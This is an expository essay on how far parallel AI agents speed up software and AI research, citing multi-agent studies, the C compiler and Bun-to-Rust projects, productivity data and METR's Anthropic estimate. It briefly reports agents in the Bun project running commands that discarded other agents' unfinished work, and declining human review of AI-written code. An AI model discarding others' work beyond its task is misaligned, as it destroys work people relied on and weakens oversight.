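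*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compared one agent with five team designs on questions that require several facts, using the same number of thinking tokens for each. The single agent matched or beat the teams unless it had trouble using the information in its context. The paper concludes that many of the benefits other researchers attributed to teamwork came from extra computing power and differences in how agents use their context.

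Neither study measures λ, which describes how much faster work goes when a company adds workers without taking tokens away from the others. A team of ten agents that only matches a single agent's score on the same total tokens would still be valuable if it finished in a tenth of the time. Kim and colleagues found that delays grew with the number of agents, but a single agent needed only about seven turns to do their tasks, which leaves little work to divide.

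*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025) describes 14 kinds of failure in teams of agents, which expert reviewers identified by studying five systems on 150 tasks, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). Agents ignored their roles, repeated work, forgot earlier results and checked answers badly. Clearer roles and better orchestration were not enough to prevent these failures.

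*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes a larger collection of 1,642 recorded runs from the same project, with failures in system design, understanding between agents, and verification. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes the project's conclusion that better models alone won't fix all of these. None of these accounts reports a test with different numbers of agents, so they help explain the penalty but don't measure it.

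### Agents that share what they learn

Wang and colleagues also tested teams of ten agents that had no manager or assigned roles but could all post notes to a shared forum. On Graph Node Classification, a team averaged 79.0 points, while the best of ten separate agents averaged 69.1. The same pattern held on eight of the 12 tasks. On one task in formal mathematics, a team of ten averaged 23.2 points, while the best of 100 separate agents scored 19.0.

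The benefit seen in smaller teams didn't continue in larger ones. Wang and colleagues tried single teams of up to 100 agents on four tasks, and the score fell between 64 and 100 agents on all four. Ten separate teams of ten beat one team of 100 by 8% to 30%. On two of the tasks, 100 agents that never communicated also beat the team of 100. The paper cites earlier research in which large groups of people and of language models tended to settle on one solution and lose their variety.

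The best size for one team doesn't limit how many agents are useful overall, because an AI company could run many small teams. With 100 agents, teams of ten scored 27% higher on average than separate agents. But if all the teams work on the same problem, adding teams amounts to making repeated attempts, and the gain from those grows very slowly.

Small teams could partly make up for a weaker model. For the price of five GPT-5.6-sol agents, teams of the small Qwen model scored higher on four of eight tasks.

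The evidence about roles is mixed. Wang and colleagues found that teams of ten did worse when an agent assigned the work. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) reports that on GPU programming tasks, agents that had specialised roles and shared their findings wrote code that took 1.9% to 27.5% less time to run than code from independent agents, and 1.3% to 33.9% less than code from agents that shared findings without having roles. These ranges imply that in at least one case, sharing without roles produced slower code than not sharing.

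Communication also doesn't stop agents from getting stuck. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four separate agents beat one on three of four tasks, by 21% on one of them. A team that communicated did better than separate agents on one task and slightly worse on another. Its progress still leveled off. Making the agents start new sessions helped more, putting the team 15% ahead of separate agents on one task.

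### Training models and using scarce chips

Experiments on model training are the closest to AI research, and their results conflict. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, four agents did no better than one at improving the training of nanochat, a small language model.

*AutoScientists* (2026) projects that its runs would take about 26 rounds with two agents, 10 with four and 8 with nine if all the agents worked at the same time. Each agent makes one call to the model per round. Going from two agents to nine would make the work 3.25 times as fast, which implies a λ of 0.78, but almost all of the gain would come from going from two to four.

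*AutoScientists* also describes a test that kept the team the same and changed only the number of GPUs for its nanochat experiments. Going from one GPU to four cut the average time per experiment by a factor of 2.18. The speedup was less than fourfold because the agents still had to think and to read and write files, which extra GPUs couldn't speed up. By Amdahl's formula, this work took about 28% of the original time. In AI 2027, the situation is reversed, with plenty of labour and few chips.

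Extra agents may just wait in a queue when chips are scarce. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) describes a system that ran more than a thousand agent sessions at once to write GPU code. Early on, about five requests were waiting for each GPU, yet the GPUs were busy only 13% of the time, because each agent kept its GPU reserved while it compiled its code. After the system's developers moved compiling out of the reserved time and made several other changes, the same GPUs tested 3.6 times as many programs per hour.

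This supports Kokotajlo and Lifland's view that AI companies could waste less computing power, though here the gain came from better scheduling, not more workers. The developers think more agents would probably have lengthened the queue, but they haven't tested this by changing the number of agents.

*AIRA_2* (2026) models scores on AI research tasks with the formula 100 × g / (g + 1), where g is proportional to the product of the logarithms of working time and the number of agents (with constants inside each logarithm). The formula may be useful for planning, but its developers chose a form with diminishing returns before fitting it to their results, so the diminishing returns are an assumption.

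The largest team, described in *Avalon-M1* (2026), worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 agents worked at once in the group that produced OpenAI's proof, while researchers moved agents between problems and passed on insights. There is no smaller team to compare it with, and nobody attempted the problem with a single agent. *Avalon-M1* also mentions that Anthropic tested teams of 1 to 100 agents on 24-hour tasks with Claude Opus 5.5 and found that larger teams scored higher, with diminishing returns.

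### A C compiler and a million lines of Rust

Two large software projects show what can make work divisible among agents. In February 2026, Anthropic researcher Carlini described in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* how 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions for a processor. In two weeks, for just under $20,000, the agents wrote 100,000 lines of code that can compile the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system).

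At first, the agents used existing test suites to divide the work. Each agent chose a different failing test and created a file to tell the others it had taken it. Once 99% of the tests passed, each agent worked on compiling a different open-source program. The agents got stuck when they tried to compile the Linux kernel, because it was one giant task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes, so having 16 agents didn't help.

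Carlini solved this with GCC, an established compiler. A test program compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If the resulting kernel failed, the cause was in that selection, so different agents could look for different bugs. This new way of testing raised the number of agents that could usefully work on the kernel, and is a small example of what Trammell calls parallelization technology.

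Adding new features to the compiler often broke old ones, and the programs it produced ran less efficiently than GCC's did with all optimisations turned off. According to the programmer Simon Willison (2026), the compiler expert Chris Lattner was generally impressed, but thought that automating implementation makes design more important.

In the second, larger project, Claude agents translated Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun had about 535,000 lines of Zig code, and Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, reports that the translation took 11 days and cost about $165,000. Sumner created Bun and now works for Anthropic, which owns it. He used about 50 workflows, automated loops in which some agents wrote code and others reviewed it. He estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year.

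The old code specified what each new file had to do, so agents could translate 1,448 files in parallel. They followed a guide to translating common patterns that Sumner and Claude had prepared. Bun's tests, which made more than a million checks, were written in TypeScript, so they worked for both versions. The first full translation produced about 16,000 compiler errors, which served as a list of jobs to divide among the agents.

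Up to 64 agents worked at once, but only a quarter of them fixed errors. In each loop, one agent made a fix, two reviewed it and a fourth applied their corrections. Early on, the agents shared one copy of the code, and some disrupted the others by running commands that set aside or discarded everyone's unfinished changes. Sumner banned those commands and divided the agents among four copies, since 64 copies wouldn't fit on the disk. One slow file search could still freeze the disk for minutes.

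The finished translation had 19 known regressions, meaning things that used to work and no longer did. The team has since fixed all of them. Willison independently confirmed that the Rust version runs inside Claude Code, Anthropic's widely used coding tool.

The token counts suggest that these agents spent much of their time on things other than generating text. If all 16 compiler agents had worked throughout the two weeks, each would have averaged about 7 tokens a second. The equivalent figure for Bun's 64 agents is 11. Typical generation speed is about 50 tokens a second, so the agents presumably spent the rest of their time reading, compiling, testing or idle.

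Neither project gives a value for λ, because nobody repeated either project with fewer agents. Both had a finished product to imitate or standard tests to pass, which open-ended research usually lacks.

### From 1 to 1,024 agents

Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agensh*, did vary the number of agents on similar work. The agents could run a finished program but not read its code, and had six hours to write one that behaved the same way. All used GPT-5.6-sol. With no orchestrator, they announced what they were working on, shared findings and merged their own changes. The programs were the five hardest in a benchmark, including pandoc, which converts documents between formats.

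| Agents | Hidden tests passed, average of five programs | Hidden tests passed, pandoc |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.3% | 33.9% |
| 8 | 20.7% | – |
| 32 | 26.5% | – |
| 128 | 28.8% | 50.9% |
| 1,024 | – | 55.1% |

The small gains in final score from adding agents are a poor measure of speedup, because a larger team gets further in six hours and then faces tests that are probably harder to pass. Its score therefore reflects both crowding and the growing difficulty of the work. The time each team takes to reach the same score is a better measure. On pandoc, 8 agents had passed 30% of the tests at the 90-minute check, 32 agents at 60 minutes and 128 agents at 30 minutes. A team with 16 times as many agents was therefore three times as fast, which implies a λ of 0.40.

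However, the agents started one at a time, 30 seconds apart, so only about 60 of the 128 had started after half an hour, and an average of about 30 had been working during that time. Using that average, nearly four times as many agents were three times as fast, which gives a λ of 0.81. If the checks were half an hour apart, the true speedup could be as low as 2 or well above 3.

| Comparison | Increase in agents | Speedup | Implied λ |
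|---|---|---|---|
| Pandoc, 8 to 128 agents | 16 times | 3 | 0.40 |
| The same, counting the average number at work | 3.9 times | 3 | 0.81 |
| *AutoScientists*, 2 to 4 agents (projected) | 2 times | 2.6 | 1.38 |
| *AutoScientists*, 4 to 9 agents (projected) | 2.25 times | 1.25 | 0.28 |
| Repeated attempts with a 10% chance, 1 to 10 agents (calculated) | 10 times | 6.5 | 0.81 |
| The same, 1 to 100 agents (calculated) | 100 times | 10 | 0.50 |

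AI 2027's figures imply a λ of about 0.53 for crowding alone, which is well within this range, but the range is too wide to confirm it. There are also reasons to expect a lower λ in open-ended research. Pandoc has many features that agents can build separately, and an agent can check its work in seconds by running the original. A new training method may not divide into separate parts, and testing it may take days on scarce chips. The experiments also used far fewer than 50,000 agents.

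Pandoc's separate features may also explain why Zhan and colleagues still saw gains at 1,024 agents when Wang and colleagues saw losses at 100. Many agents can each add something to a program, but Wang and colleagues counted only a team's single best solution. The two studies also used different models, and a stronger model may coordinate better.

Large teams can also use more tokens per agent than smaller ones. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that agents building web applications each used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight. Doubling a team beyond that size more than doubled its total token use. Zhan and colleagues gave every team the same amount of time, not the same number of tokens.

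### How alike are the copies?

Kim and colleagues measured how similar the agents' outputs were by converting them to lists of numbers, called vectors, and comparing their directions. A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means the outputs are unrelated. The average was 0.48 for agents that never communicated, 0.50 for those that debated as equals and 0.41 for those with an orchestrator. An orchestrator can give agents different jobs, which may explain the lower similarity.

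The study has no comparable figure for people, so it can't show whether 0.48 is high for copies of one model. Thirty people who answered the same question would also write similar things. Teams with similarity above 0.50 tended to do slightly worse, but the correlation between similarity and success was only −0.136, so similarity explains about 2% of the variation in success.

Similar mistakes would matter more than similar wording, and this measure doesn't separate the two. If the errors of 30 copies had a correlation of 0.48, averaging their estimates would be only about as accurate as averaging two independent ones (30 / (1 + 29 × 0.48) ≈ 2). With a correlation that high, most of the copies in a large team would add little on questions of judgment, where no test can identify the best answer.

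Mixing different models, an obvious remedy, has worked poorly so far. Kim and colleagues tried 13 mixed teams on web browsing. Those with an orchestrator did 12.6 percentage points worse on average than teams of only the stronger model. One exception, a team in which a weak Anthropic model directed strong ones, scored 0.42, compared with 0.32 for strong models alone. Mixed teams whose agents worked as peers did 2 points better, mostly because of the stronger model in the mix. These tests mostly combined strong and weak models, so they provide little evidence about mixing equally good models with different weaknesses.

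Giving copies different instructions or histories may be more promising. Specialised roles helped in *AReaL-RSI*, and fresh sessions helped in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*. Agents built from one model can also do quite different work without being given different roles. In *Agensh*, some agents came to specialise in reviewing or merging code even though all had the same instructions apart from their names. But the compiler agents often rewrote functions that already existed, so Carlini assigned one of them to remove the duplicates.

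AI 2027 multiplies the pace of research by 0.25 to 0.95 to account for the loss of variety among copies. None of these experiments can narrow that range, because none compares copies with an equally capable group of varied people. They suggest that the loss depends partly on how a company organises its agents, since assigning roles, starting fresh sessions and splitting agents into small separate teams each seem to preserve some variety. These methods would not help with a problem that no copy of the model can solve, such as half the problems in the example of correlated failures.

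## How much have many agents sped up real software and AI development?

Tests with a fixed score leave out much of what a real project involves, such as deciding what to build, reviewing changes and releasing the result. Enough programmers now use coding agents that researchers can measure how much of the gain remains after review and release.

### From lines of code to finished software

The largest study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. It combines public records of their work with Microsoft's data on who used AI tools. It compares each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools.

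Autocomplete alone raised the number of commits by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%. The effect of all three kinds of tool together depends on what is counted:

| Measure | Output with AI tools, relative to output without them |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
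| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with further effort, such as review and design decisions. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, so extra code is a very poor replacement for people's attention. If human effort at the next stage stays fixed, even unlimited output from the stage before can't multiply that stage's output by more than

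(1 − θ)^(σ / (σ − 1))

where σ is the elasticity and θ is the percentage rise in the next stage's output when its input from the stage before rises by 1%. With a σ of 0.25, the cap is 1.26 if θ is 0.5 and 2.15 if θ is 0.9. A tool that helps near the end of the chain is therefore worth more than an equally powerful one near the beginning, because its gains pass through fewer stages.

The number of releases may understate the benefit, since each release now contains about 2.2 times as many commits. Still, data from four app stores give little sign of a benefit that release counts miss. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025 in three of the stores, but total use of new apps in the apps' first three months hasn't risen in any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them.

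Developers also chose when to adopt the tools, and some may have done so just as they started a busy project. Demirer and colleagues checked for this by running the same analysis on coding tools without AI, but no such check can rule it out. Their data also omit software that companies write for internal use, which includes most of the code at an AI company. They published the study as a working paper, without peer review.

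### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their merged pull requests per person within a year. The company put no limit on their use of AI tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer's monthly pull requests rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09.

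That comparison includes everything else that changed at the company. To isolate the effect of AI, He et al. compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, and subtracted the change among their coworkers in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and the rest of the gain came with further use.

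The size of the effect is uncertain because nobody assigned the tools at random. Two methods that compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI put the average gain at 14% and 18%, and neither result is statistically significant at the 5% level. He et al. think these estimates are too low because the methods wrongly attribute some of AI's effect to a company-wide rise in early 2026.

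The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects that began in 2022 or later, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones.

The company's spending and output suggest steeply diminishing returns to AI labour. Between July 2025 and April 2026, its monthly spending on Claude Code rose about 20-fold per developer, from $42 to $856, while pull requests per developer rose only about 1.7-fold. If tokens were the only kind of labour, those figures would imply a λ of 0.18. The true value is probably higher, because people still did part of the work and the spending figures omit Cursor, an AI tool that the company dropped during this period.

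Developers also had more code to review. The company's pull requests rose 3.1-fold from early 2025, while the number of reviewers rose 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share with automated review rose from 19% to 84%. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes, so there was no obvious collapse in quality, but that measure misses defects nobody has noticed yet.

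Human review is therefore not a fixed limit, since a company can choose to do less of it. Some AI developers may be doing so already. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public code from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those that did. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once, the rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before such tools were in use, and later fell below 30%.

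### Inside Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, so direct evidence has to come from inside companies. Much of that evidence consists of the companies' own figures, such as those in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, and, from September 2026, Campbell's (2026) *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. These figures measure how much of the work AI does, which can rise a great deal without much change in the pace of progress.

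The number of agents is no longer the main constraint at Anthropic. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, the agents that employees direct interactively worked six times as many hours as the employees did. Employees produced more code, closed more sales and processed more contracts as they adopted AI. But reading everything their agents wrote would take even non-technical employees half the working week.

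According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, the same study found that agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for a person. If that wait doesn't change, even an agent that does its own part instantly would make a session at most 1.25 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. An employee can run several agents and answer one while the others work, but beyond some number, each added agent makes the others wait longer unless the employee approves work without reading it. The share of interactive sessions that employees spent setting up and supervising AI rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026.

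METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the best estimate of progress itself. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, and let it interview staff. The Argentine newspaper Diario Popular reports the main results in *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development, and doesn't think faster growth in computing power explains it.

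If AI accounts for 80% of the extra progress, it made overall progress about 1.7 times as fast. If about half of progress comes from software, as AI 2027 assumes, software progress was about 2.4 times as fast. In its revised model, the AI 2027 team estimated a speedup of only 1.1 times for late 2025. Either the speedup grew quickly over the following year or one of the two figures is wrong.

The 1.9 figure may well be too high, because METR's index measures tasks whose results are easy to check, on which AI may improve unusually fast, and because progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. METR gives a wider range of 1.3 to 3 to allow for such problems.

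Outsiders can't check the result either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, including that AI is speeding up research by an amount that is hard to determine.

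Employees report much larger speedups than METR estimates. Diario Popular reports that in informal polls, some said the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. Anthropic's researchers still use AI mainly as an assistant, so they have plenty of work to do themselves even when it greatly speeds up individual tasks.

### Good engineers, poor researchers

OpenAI said in July 2026 that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later stages of training a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out that this isn't mentioned in the system card, OpenAI's 81-page safety and capability report on GPT-5.6 Sol. Newman, who raised the objection from Amdahl's law, is a co-author of the paper.

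Kirgis and colleagues tested agents directly on AI research by giving them the questions behind two unpublished papers and asking the papers' authors to grade the results. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives inputs unlike its training data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use and separate credit for GPUs. It could also delegate work to other agents.

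The agents reviewed the literature, repaired failing GPU systems, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. The original authors scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. One author called the experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand". The agents had started with hypotheses much like the authors' own, but abandoned them after small, weak tests.

A larger workforce would probably not have helped, since both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The agents had copies of the model review their drafts, and these reviewers never recommended acceptance and raised many of the problems the authors later found. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of trying a different approach.

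A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures. But two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the work, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also don't know how much of the work at AI companies is this open-ended. If most of it is improving a clear score, agents with poor research judgment could still speed it up considerably.

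### Does the speedup sustain itself?

AI could make research faster without setting off a continuing acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress keeps getting faster with no growth in staff or chips. In their model, this happens when the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

- The return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They set it at 1, because each has roughly tripled every year.
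- The increase in research effort from each extra point of AI capability, measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.
- The number of points gained when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient, which is around 6.5.

The second number therefore has to be at least 1 / 6.5, or about 15% more research effort per point. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7.

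Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual increase from engineers' reports. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic engineers later estimated that a newer model made them four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than 3.7 Sonnet, so the gain is about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). A gain of 15% per point would have made engineers about nine times as productive.

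Even 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated their gain, and engineering is only part of research. The 15% threshold may also be too low, because they assume that research effort tripled each year even though companies have recently devoted much more computing power to AI coding. If research effort instead quadrupled each year, the threshold would be 19%.

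However, 9% is an average since early 2025, and the effect of each extra point has probably been rising, so the acceleration could become self-sustaining soon even if it wasn't during that period. We can't infer the size of the parallelization penalty from this calculation, because the return to research is another estimate of the ratio λ / β.

Partial automation can also speed up progress temporarily. Suppose two parts of a training process each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Progress speeds up at first, but even if that part eventually needs almost no computing power, the whole process becomes only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check. The acceleration at Anthropic could partly be a temporary speedup of this kind.

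### What today's agents can test

None of the agents in these studies meets AI 2027's definition of a superhuman coder, let alone a superhuman AI researcher, so a speedup of 1.3 or 1.9 today doesn't refute a forecast of 5 or 25 for much better AIs. But it is evidence about how much partial automation speeds up progress, and there are two reasonable ways to read it.

On the pessimistic reading, forecasters should expect most of any gain in coding to disappear before it reaches the final result. In AI 2027, coding 100 times as fast makes research 5 times as fast, which preserves 35% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. In the data from Demirer and colleagues, only about 25% of the gain in commits and 9% of the gain in lines of code reaches releases. At those rates, coding 100 times as fast would make research 3.2 or 1.5 times as fast. With an elasticity as low as 0.25, the surviving share would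 fall further as coding got faster.

On the optimistic reading, most of the loss occurs in work that people still do, so it will shrink as AI takes over that work. The company that He and colleagues studied already automates much of its code review. And if METR's estimate is right, agents well short of a superhuman coder may already have more than doubled the pace of software progress at Anthropic. That would make a fivefold speedup from much better agents quite plausible.

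The pessimistic reading is much more relevant to the superhuman coder, which still depends on people's judgment, than to the superhuman AI researcher. Neither reading gives a value for crowding among AI researchers that need no supervision. People still directed the agents in all of these studies, and none of the studies varied only the number of agents.
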